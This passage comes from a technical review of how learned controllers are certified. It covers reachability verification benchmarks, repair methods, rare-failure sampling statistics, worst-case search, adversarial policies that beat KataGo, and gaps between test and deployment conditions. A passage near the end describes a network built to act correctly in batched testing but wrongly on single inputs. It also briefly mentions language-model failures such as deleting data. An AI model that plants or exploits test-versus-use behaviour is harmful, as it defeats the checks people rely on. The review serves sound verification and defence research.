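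| 22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight results. JuliaReach tried only the middle acceleration and agrees on those four.

No network could have passed at the two fastest descents, because the benchmark limits the pilot's acceleration to a third of gravity. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and descends at 25.5 ft/s will be 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot immediately pulls up as hard as permitted. A falsified result can therefore be due to an impossible requirement rather than a bad controller.

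The "worst" column also falls slightly short of a worst-case guarantee. The original requirement covers every sequence of accelerations the pilot might choose. The two tools simplified this by assuming the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together at that moment. A gentler acceleration early on might prompt different advice and lead to a worse outcome later, and the tools did not rule this out.

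#### How the tools compare

The tools' results agree on most of the problems they share. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all falsified the airplane controller, and JuliaReach did so by starting every uncertain quantity at its highest value. The table below shows the larger differences, with a dash where a tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
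| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.1 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | falsified, 0.03 s | verified, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s | – | verified, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | – | unknown, 9.5 s |
| Navigation, standard | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | – | not verified |
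| Navigation, robust | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 33 s | verified, 7.6 s |

No tool is best on every problem. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA on the quadrotor but gave a definite answer for the double pendulum, which CORA could not. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with the starting set shrunk to a hundredth of its width in each of six directions, or a trillionth of its volume. When one tool returns "unknown", engineers have good reason to try another.

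The tools gave conflicting results for the single pendulum because they checked different models. Immrax checked a variant with continuous control, as it did for the cruise controller, while the other tools updated the output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. In the continuous variant, the pendulum reaches its permitted range slightly too late. Both results are correct for their own model, so a user would have to know which model matches the real hardware. For attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's result as falsified in a table but as verified in the text.

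### What size of controller tools can verify in late 2026

The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and nine outputs. This is roughly the range that general-purpose tools can verify in a closed loop in late 2026, and they may fail even within it. Tools can analyse some much larger networks without the physical system. A controller that works directly from camera images is far outside the closed-loop range. Lin and colleagues handle a camera-based system by leaving out the camera and assuming a limit on the error of its position estimate.

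The number of neurons in a controller is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. CORA verified the unicycle controller, which has 500 neurons, in 8 seconds, but needed almost seven minutes for the standard navigation controller, which has 128. Difficulty also depends on the width of the starting set, the number of control steps, the physics, the margin and how the controller was trained.

Progress on the competition's problems has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 12 benchmarks, which five tools, including NNV, attempted that year. The four tools that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

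### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Faster progress has come from making the controller easier to verify. One common method alternates between training and searching for states that violate the certificate's condition, then adding these counterexamples to the training data. Li and colleagues warn that the resulting network may still be hard to verify, because its bounds can be loose even when no counterexamples are known.

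Certified training adjusts the network's weights to improve the worst-case bound. α,β-CROWN calculates this bound with ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so the training program can work out how each weight affects it. Where the bound stays too loose, the program splits the region and continues training on the smaller pieces. Li and colleagues report that, for a two-dimensional quadrotor, this produced a model that could be verified five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples.

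### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, blocking the final unsafe action is often too late, because a car may already be going too fast to stop. Retraining the network can fix one fault and create another. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, a method that uses the failed reachability analysis to find where changing an earlier action would help.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and return one fixed action per cell. Within a cell, the action is known exactly, so the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's output. The controllers in the study are digital circuits trained in much the same way as neural networks.

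If the computed set touches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for other actions that would avoid it. If there are none, it moves back one step and searches again, requiring safety for one more step. It records states from which no action can prevent a failure so that it doesn't examine them twice. A solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs together, preferring actions close to the original ones. ReachECO resumes the analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect. Any controller it returns comes with a proof, but it may instead stop with "unknown".

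The researchers tested ReachECO on a simpler car-following task than the competition's, in which the lead car drives at constant speed and the only requirement is to avoid a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and certified them for all time. With full knowledge of the states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed about 8 percent of the cells. Without that knowledge, it took about 19 seconds and changed 13 percent. Retraining the same controllers on failures found by a verifier also led to a proof, but changed 97 percent of the cells.

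ReachECO also certified three controllers for a version of the docking task. These controllers were the researchers' own circuits, so the competition's docking network remains unverified. Repairing the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation changed 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.

A third task, steering a car, shows that a failed proof can be hard to interpret. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The sampled runs had almost never entered several of those cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair had removed rare, real failures or only states that the over-approximation had added.

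## Finding and counting failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Engineers cannot always get a worst-case proof, for example because the controller reads camera images or because nobody has usable equations for the physics. If the controller must also fail extremely rarely, they have to learn about rare failures from runs. At 99 percent confidence, the sample-size formula gives these numbers of runs, none of which may fail:

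| Failure probability to support | Runs needed | Driving time at 5 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 2.7 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | 27 days |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million | 267 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 4.6 billion | 730 years |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to bound the failure probability at one in a million from 4.6 million to 6.6 million. Measuring the probability takes even more runs than bounding it. The standard error of the estimate, as a share of the true probability, is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A 10 percent error therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if the controller fails once in a million.

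Whether this is practical depends on how long a run takes. A thousand processors, each simulating two cars a thousand times faster than real time, would finish the last row of the table in under seven hours. Tests with real cars cannot run faster than real time, and a simulator that renders camera images may barely reach that speed.

### Arguments against relying on tests alone

Aviation faced this problem long before learned controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure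 would not be enough for a good estimate of the failure probability.

The calculation treats the software as a black box that fails at a constant rate, and assumes that every copy runs in real time under operating conditions. Butler and Finelli looked for ways to relax these assumptions. Running tests faster than real time would help with a system that rarely receives input. A program that receives one input a month, and takes 0.1 seconds to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second and usually uses most of its computer's capacity, so its tests can't be sped up much.

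Another idea was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six programs. By that trend, just finding the last bug that would have to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They also considered three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each is wrong once in a million executions and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But if they tend to fail on the same inputs, a system that executes once per second could fail in as many as 1 percent of hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and produced far more shared errors than independence would predict. Testing cannot establish independence at the level required, because if shared errors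 occurred once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show none.

None of this depends on who or what wrote the program, so it applies equally to a neural network. The most outdated assumption is that testing happens in real time. In principle, 100,000 processors simulating 100 times faster than real time could complete 10¹⁰ test hours in six weeks. The conclusion would then depend on how accurately the simulator models events that happen once in a billion flights.

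Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a test. Suppose that this person begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

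A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. For the probability of failure over the next ten hours to be one in a billion, the system must already have run for about 10¹⁰ hours without failing, the same figure as in Butler and Finelli's calculation.

The result depends on starting with no knowledge of the system's reliability. Someone with good reasons to expect an extremely reliable system could reach the same belief after a shorter test, but that belief would then rest mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including a careful development process and mathematical proof, and doubted that any of them could make up such a large difference.

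Kalra and Paddock applied the sample-size formula to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate for American drivers in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile is an independent trial, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

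Stronger claims take longer to test. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. More common events are easier to measure. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and the fleet could do that in two months.

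Kalra and Paddock assumed that the human death rate is known exactly and doesn't change, although it had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 in two decades. Their calculation also requires the cars' failure rate to stay the same throughout the test, so a major software update would restart the count. The number of years depends mostly on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. At the same pace, a fleet of 3,000, about the size of Waymo's in the school-bus inquiry, would take five months to drive that distance and 17 years to drive the 11 billion miles. By then the passengers and everyone else on the road would have been part of the test, so the argument still holds for evidence gathered before release.

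### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses fewer runs by making failures more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. Let p(z) be the probability of conditions z under the operating distribution and q(z) their probability in the test (for continuous quantities, both are densities). Engineers draw n runs from q and estimate the failure probability as

(1/n) × the sum, over the failed runs, of p(z)/q(z)

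Each run has weight p(z)/q(z), so a failure that the test makes 1,000 times as common counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average if q gives some probability to every condition in which the controller can fail.

Suppose that the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one run out of 10,000, and that a cruise controller fails in 20 percent of those runs and in no others. Its true failure probability is then 0.00002, and 1,000 ordinary runs have only a 2 percent chance of including a failure. The engineers instead put an emergency stop into half of their 1,000 runs. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 of the 500 fail, the estimate is

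(100 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00002

This is the correct value, with a standard error of about 9.5 percent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

### How a missed failure region makes the estimate too low

The engineers in this example knew which condition was dangerous. Suppose the controller also fails in one of every 10,000 runs without an emergency stop, because low sun blinds a sensor. The true failure probability is now about 0.00012, six times as high as before. The 500 runs without an emergency stop have only a 5 percent chance of including one of these new failures.

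In the other 95 percent of tests, the engineers get about 0.00002 again, with the same small standard error. When a sun failure turns up, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002, which is 17 times too high. The estimate is correct when averaged over many tests, but almost any single test gives a figure that looks precise and is much too low. If every run had included an emergency stop, the engineers could not have found the sun failures in any test, and even the average would have been wrong.

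Real systems have too many uncertain quantities for engineers to choose the distribution q by hand, so a program usually learns it from early runs. The program starts with a broad distribution, finds the runs that came closest to failing and shifts the distribution towards them. Helal and Elvira (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, 2025) warn that a method that keeps moving a single distribution towards the worst sample can settle on one kind of failure and neglect the rest.

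In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) tested several such methods on a simulated F-16 fighter. The aircraft is diving at 950 feet when an automatic system takes over, levels the wings and pulls up. The roll and pitch sensors drift at random, so each run involves 202 random quantities. A run fails if the aircraft hits the ground or stalls. The controller is not a neural network, but the sampling methods use no information about its internals. Ordinary sampling gave a reference failure probability of 0.000611.

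Each method built q from eight bell curves. The full version learns how all 202 quantities vary together, while the low-rank version describes each curve by its eight most important directions plus uniform noise. The researchers adapted q in two ways. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits it to the worst fifth of the runs, and the sequential method moves the samples towards failure in small random steps. Over 50 trials, these were the results:

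| Sampling distribution and method | Average error | Standard deviation of the error | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, cross-entropy | −49% | 62 points | 69,000 |
| Low-rank, sequential | −64% | 21 points | 158,800 |
| Full, cross-entropy | −99.9% | under 0.1 point | 108,600 |
| Full, sequential | −99.8% | under 0.1 point | 171,600 |

The full versions produced stalls but no collisions with the ground. Those stalls must have been very unlikely, since their weights added up to about a thousandth of the true probability. An engineer who repeated the analysis 50 times to check it would have got nearly the same wrong answer each time.

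The low-rank versions found both kinds of failure, but their estimates averaged about half the true value or less. With 69,000 runs, ordinary sampling would have produced about 42 failures and a standard error of about 15 percent, so it would have been more accurate than all four methods on this problem. Importance sampling did much better on a vibrating oscillator with 200 random quantities. The low-rank cross-entropy method was correct to within a few percent after 30,000 runs, while ordinary sampling needs about 1.1 million runs to be that precise. The full versions' estimates were again 99.9 percent too low.

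Kruse and colleagues could measure these errors because failures were common enough for ordinary sampling to estimate their probability accurately. If the failure probability were one in a billion, engineers would have no such reference and no easy way to tell whether their case resembled the oscillator or the F-16.

### Turning a weighted estimate into a guarantee

A small standard error is not a percentile guarantee, and the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to weighted failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that does. They draw a share α of the runs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), because every condition remains at least 1 − α times as likely as in normal use. With m for the weighted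 estimate and V for the variance of the weighted results, the failure probability is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

m + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The last term allows for failures that the test missed. In the emergency-stop example, n is 1,000, W is about 2 and δ is 0.01, so the term is 0.025. The guaranteed bound is therefore 2.5 percent, although the estimate was 0.002 percent. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs without a failure gives a better bound of 0.46 percent.

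A better choice of q can shrink V but not the last term. Even with W at its minimum of 1, a bound of one in a million at 99 percent confidence would take more than 12 million runs, compared with 4.6 million for an ordinary test without failures. Other formulas have the same difficulty, because a test that samples some conditions more often has to sample others less often, and the controller may have an undiscovered fault in those others. Importance sampling therefore cannot avoid the large sample counts unless engineers know something about where failures can occur. For example, if a proof ruled out failure in every run without an emergency stop, 459 successful runs with an emergency stop would be enough. They would limit the failure rate in such runs to 1 percent, and only one run in 10,000 includes an emergency stop, so the overall failure rate would be at most one in a million.

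The method is more useful when failures are less rare. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a car that has to brake behind another. They computed the supposedly safe starting states for braking at 8 m/s², but then let the car brake at only 3 m/s² so that a few starts led to a crash. The true failure probability was 0.00845. The gap between their bound and this value shrank roughly as 1/n, while the gap for the ordinary binomial bound shrank at about 1/√n.

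In a second test, a quadrotor with 12 state variables had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, with an error rate δ of one in a million, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound 0.0143. The true value was about 0.0137. The region from which the researchers drew extra runs did not contain all the failures, so they drew only 15 percent of the runs from it.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

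Subset simulation replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. Suppose 10 percent of cruise control runs have a cost above −15. The program starts new runs near that 10 percent and raises the threshold until only 10 percent of the new runs exceed it, perhaps at −11. After six stages, the threshold reaches 0, and the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, this takes 6,000 runs instead of millions.

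The runs within a stage are not independent, because the program produces each one by slightly changing another. The method also relies on near misses leading to failures, so it works well for a controller whose cost rises steadily as the lead car brakes harder. If low sun causes a sudden failure in runs that otherwise go perfectly, the costs give no sign of it, and the stages may move toward other conditions instead.

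In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about language models, where an event such as deleting important data either happens or doesn't. They use a separate training signal to find a good q, and they tested the method on events with independently known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events with a probability below one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The average 95th-percentile error on the smaller of their two models was a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude). That can be accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to certify a limit.

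### Searching for the worst run

Falsification looks for a single failure instead of counting failures. A program runs the closed loop under some conditions z, records the cost J(z), changes z in a way that will probably raise the cost, and repeats. If the program can calculate the gradient of J, it follows it uphill. Otherwise it can fit a rough model to the costs recorded so far, or train a second network that is rewarded for making the controller fail.

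Suppose the search finds a run with a cost of 3. If the run's conditions lie in the covered set, the worst-case guarantee at a threshold of 0 is false, and the worst cost is at least 3. If a verifier has also proved that no cost exceeds 7, the worst cost is between 3 and 7. The search doesn't show how often such runs occur, because the program deliberately chose conditions that lead to high costs.

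An unsuccessful search proves much less. Imagine that the cost depends only on where the lead car starts, between 90 and 110 m. It has a broad peak of −4 near 92 m and a narrow peak of 3 between 104.9 and 105.1 m. A search that always moves uphill reaches the narrow peak only if it starts there, which a random start does 1 percent of the time. Twenty searches would have an 82 percent chance of all ending at −4, and their agreement would look reassuring. An engineer would need a further assumption to conclude that no failure exists, such as that the cost has only one peak or that it can change no faster than a known rate.

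The same difficulty affects methods that measure a safety margin. In *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, Crespo, Kenny and Giesy start from a system's expected parameters, such as its masses and stiffnesses, and search for the smallest change that breaks a requirement. Every smaller change should then be safe. Unlike ordinary sampling, this search does not need more computation as failures become rarer. But if it stops at a local optimum, a smaller change may also break a requirement, and the region assumed to be safe would then contain failures. They recommend testing some points inside the region and restarting the search from any that fail, but acknowledge that this gives no absolute guarantee.

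### Worst-case search on learned network controllers

A search for a controller's worst performance often finds conditions in which no controller could do well, such as the two fastest descents in VerticalCAS. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes REGUARD, a program that instead searches for the largest regret, which is the gap between what the learned controller achieves and what another controller achieves under the same conditions. REGUARD trains a neural network to propose changes in conditions such as bandwidth and packet loss, one step at a time. It then runs the learned controller and several conventional ones under those conditions and compares the learned controller with the best conventional one.

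REGUARD was applied to three learned controllers. Sage decides how fast to send data over a network, Park assigns jobs to servers, and Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video. In the conditions that REGUARD found, Sage fell 63.8 percent short of the best conventional method, compared with 1.7 percent in normal traffic. For Park, the figures were 43.5 and 0.3 percent. In one case, Sage slowed down so much on a fast connection with occasional packet loss that it sent 94 percent less data than BBR, a widely used conventional method.

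These gaps are lower bounds on the worst case, because some untried controller might do better than the best conventional one and some untried conditions might be worse for Sage. Hè and colleagues prove that the gap found is close to the true maximum if the search is nearly optimal and the conventional methods are nearly the best possible, but they cannot measure how far the search falls short of optimal. The choice of search affects the size of the gap found. REGUARD's gap for Sage was 1.6 times the one from random conditions, and its gap for Park was 6.2 times the largest from any competing method.

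The researchers also used the failures to write simple rules that nudge the controller's action in risky states. The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 percent of the gaps without harming normal performance. When the researchers ran the search again on the protected controllers, they still found gaps, though much smaller ones, and two more rounds of repair brought these close to the normal level. This is good evidence that the rules fixed more than the original examples, but it comes from one search method, and a different one might find other failures.

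### Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs have been through several rounds of attack and repair. Like controllers, they choose actions in a loop, though they don't control physical systems. The rules of Go are known exactly, so a failure cannot be due to an inaccurate simulator. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, plays far better than any human professional, so a percentile guarantee that it beats humans who play normally could be set very high.

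In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and about 72 percent even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human amateurs easily beat the attacking program. It wins against KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

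Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. The attack also won some games against other superhuman programs it had not trained against, so the weakness was not limited to one network. Ordinary games had almost never exposed the weakness because players trying to play well had no reason to create such positions.

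KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for several rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, a different design that might not share the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

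| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and training | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences had worked well against the original attacker, so testing them only against known attacks would have suggested that the problem was solved. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. The defended programs had learned to handle the examples they had seen but not the general pattern.

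## Checking the assumptions behind each guarantee

Both guarantees depend on assumptions that the calculations so far take as given and so cannot check. A percentile guarantee holds if the test runs are independent and come from the distribution that the controller will encounter in use. A worst-case guarantee holds if the equations allow for everything the real system can do, the covered set includes the conditions the system will encounter, and the network that runs is the one the tool analysed.

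### When use differs from the test

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If a controller is certified to succeed in 99 percent of runs under the test distribution, and the real distribution is 0.02 away, it may succeed in as few as 97 percent of real runs. A fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day could then have 300 daily failures instead of 100.

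The distance can easily reach 0.02, for example if 2 percent of real runs take place in snow and no test run did. If the controller fails whenever it snows, the success rate then falls to about 97 percent.

The same shift weakens a stricter claim more. It can lower a certified success rate of 99.99 percent to 97.99 percent, raising the failure rate to about 200 times the permitted level. Certifying a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 46,050 runs without a failure, and most of that effort is wasted if the test distribution is accurate only to within 2 percent.

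### How confidence falls with the gap

Vincent and colleagues measure the shift in the cost rather than in the conditions, so their measure also includes errors in the simulator's physics. They compare the share of runs at or below each cost in simulation and in reality, and define α as the largest amount by which the simulated share exceeds the real one. Changes that only lower the cost of runs do not count toward α. If the simulator's physics is right and only the conditions differ, α is at most the total variation distance between the simulated and real conditions.

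For the bound that uses the k-th lowest of n costs, the guaranteed confidence falls to

Bin(k − 1; n, τ + α)

The only change from the original formula is that τ + α replaces τ. To correct the bound, an engineer certifies the level τ + α in the simulator and claims only τ for the real system. This is what happens at τ = 0.99 and an intended confidence of 99 percent:

| Gap α | Guaranteed confidence of the uncorrected 459-run test | Runs needed with the correction |
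|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 459 |
| 0.002 | 97.5% | 574 |
| 0.005 | 90% | 919 |
| 0.008 | 60% | 2,301 |
| 0.009 | 37% | 4,603 |
| 0.01 | 0% | no number is enough |

Once the gap is as large as the permitted failure rate, even a controller that never fails in the simulator might fail too often in use. A longer test doesn't help without the correction. With 1,000 runs and a gap of 0.005, the guaranteed confidence is 88 percent, slightly lower than with 459 runs. This is because the longer test gives a bound closer to the simulator's true quantile, leaving less margin for simulator error.

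Bounds on the mean and CVaR need a similar correction, which replaces the costs of an additional share α of the runs with the cost ceiling. In the earlier example with 1,000 cruise control runs and a ceiling of 59 m, a gap of α = 0.02 would raise the ceiling's contribution to the mean from 2.8 m to 4.0 m.

Vincent and colleagues tested the formulas by changing how widely the starting states of simulated robots varied. For the Half Cheetah, the measured confidence never fell below the predicted minimum. For the Ant, they designed bounds to tolerate gaps of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and each bound kept its intended confidence as long as the actual gap was within its tolerance.

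They acknowledge that choosing α may be difficult. Estimating it by comparing costs from real and simulated runs is hardly practical. The DKW inequality requires more than 92,000 real runs to estimate the whole cost distribution to within 0.005 at 99 percent confidence, while certifying the controller directly takes only 459. A simulator therefore saves real runs only if engineers can measure its error with fewer than 459 of them.

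### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

One less demanding way is to compare whole trajectories, as Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021) do in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*. They search for the conditions in which the simulated system has the lowest average robustness, and separately for those in which the real and simulated trajectories are farthest apart on average. For requirements whose robustness can fall by only a limited amount per metre of deviation, they combine the two results and subtract an allowance for how much robustness varies from run to run, which gives a lower limit on the real system's robustness.

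Each search fits a statistical model to the results so far, tries the conditions that could plausibly be worst, and stops when little uncertainty remains. This takes fewer real runs than searching for the worst case on the real system, but it requires a known limit on how irregular the unknown functions can be. The bounds held in a Segway test, but the "real" Segway was a noisier version of the simulator, so the test couldn't include effects that the simulator leaves out.

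A second approach adds the measured gap to the simulator as a random disturbance, then certifies the controller in that modified simulator. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes controllers designed and verified entirely in simulation, then run on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a shared laboratory. All the demonstrations succeeded, which is encouraging, but they put only a loose upper limit on the failure rate.

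A measured sim-to-real gap may also apply only to the environment where it was measured. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that a walking robot's gap differed between environments, so engineers would have to measure it again for each kind of ground.

### Distributionally robust bounds

An engineer can ask for a guarantee that holds under every distribution in a chosen set, instead of trusting one distribution. The corrected bound of Vincent and colleagues holds for every cost distribution within α of the simulator's. Other methods define the set by how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another, or by a measure from information theory.

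*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) considers every distribution with a given mean and covariance. The covariance describes how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. Engineers can estimate the mean and covariance from data without assuming that the data follow a bell curve.

The protection can be expensive. Suppose the cruise controller's cost has a mean of −20 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. If the costs followed a bell curve, CVaR at τ = 0.99 would be about −6.7, well under the threshold of 0. The largest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have is

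−20 + 5 × √(0.99/0.01) = 29.7

This figure comes from a controller whose cost is −20.5 in 99 percent of runs and 29.7 in the rest. A harmless controller can have the same mean and standard deviation, so a guarantee based only on those two numbers has to allow for the harmful one. With the same mean, a controller would need a standard deviation of about 2 m to pass.

Kishida's method applies this idea to neural networks by describing each neuron with quadratic inequalities and solving a convex optimisation problem whose matrices grow with the total number of neurons. In the closed-loop example, a network controls a linear system with two state variables, and the method computes an ellipse for the next state. The guarantee covers distributions with very heavy tails, but if the mean shifts after testing, the real distribution may no longer be one of those covered.

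### Systems that change after testing

A certificate describes the system at the time of the test, but brakes wear, batteries age, and each software update produces a new controller. Other people may also change their behavior in response to the controller. If drivers learn that automated cars always leave room, they may cut in more often, and a test with only a few automated cars on the road would not show this.

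A system can also behave differently during a test than in use. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the number format and the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which has no room for the 1, but comes to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added neurons that compute sums like this to a network that reads handwritten digits, and used the result to switch the network to giving wrong answers.

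One network was 98.11 percent accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11 percent accurate when the same processor and software handled one. Engineers who tested such a network in batches could certify it for 98 percent success, and it would then fail almost every time in a controller that receives one measurement at a time. Someone has to plant this behaviour, so it matters most for networks from an untrusted supplier. The defence is to test with exactly the hardware, software and settings of the final product.

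### Whether the model contains the real physics

In the cruise control benchmark, the follower that holds its speed stays about 15 m outside the required gap from the worst start. If a badly calibrated throttle added 0.8 m/s² to its acceleration, then after 5 seconds it would be 10 m closer to the lead car and 4 m/s faster. The higher speed adds 5.6 m to the required gap, so the follower would end up slightly too close. The benchmark's network may well correct the error, since it receives the car's measured speed, but the proofs do not cover this situation.

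The remedy is to add an error term to the equations and prove safety for every error up to some limit. A larger limit covers more errors but makes a proof harder to find, as with a cut-off for noise.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates the limit from data. For every state x and action u, it gives an interval around the model's prediction that contains the average next state of a more realistic system. Because the data come from a limited number of states, the method also needs a limit on how quickly the behaviour changes from state to state. The intervals are correct for all states and actions with a stated probability, so a proof that uses them also holds with that probability. The proof must still allow for noise around the average, which the intervals don't cover.

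Real runs can test a model but cannot fully confirm it. The model is wrong if a car starts in the covered set, experiences only disturbances that the model allows, and still goes outside the computed reachable set. If 459 independent real runs all stay inside, we can say with 99 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of such runs do, so this way of confirming the model is itself a percentile test.

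Small errors in the assumptions affect the two guarantees differently. For the percentile guarantee, a shift of 0.02 in total variation distance between the test and deployment conditions adds at most 2 percentage points to the failure rate. A worst-case proof whose model leaves out some real behaviour gives no limit on the failure rate unless we know how often that behaviour occurs.

### Whether the covered set contains the real conditions

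A car can check some of these conditions itself. In the benchmark, the starting gap is between 79 and 100 m. If the distance sensor can be off by up to 1 m, the car can rely on the proof when the reading is between 80 and 99 m and the other starting conditions are met. The assumption behind a percentile is harder to check because no single run can show that conditions follow the right distribution.

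Other conditions are impossible to check in advance. When the lead car begins to brake, the follower's controller cannot predict whether the lead car will keep braking at 2 m/s² or make an emergency stop a second later. Tyre grip is also hard to measure before the car needs it. Engineers have to make the covered set wide enough to include these possibilities from the start.

### Whether the verified network is the one that runs

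Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a common file format such as ONNX, verify the exported file, and then convert it again for the final chip. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that most published verification work assumes, without checking, that a guarantee for the exported file also holds for the original network. The export is still largely manual, and nobody verifies it.

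Developers quantize networks for small chips, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) warns that this can invalidate a proof, especially for inputs near a decision boundary, and that there is no systematic way to find the most sensitive inputs. The simplest precaution is to verify the quantized network. *TorchLean* (2026) goes further by defining the network once, in the proof language Lean, and using that definition both to run and to verify it.

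### Rounding errors in verified networks

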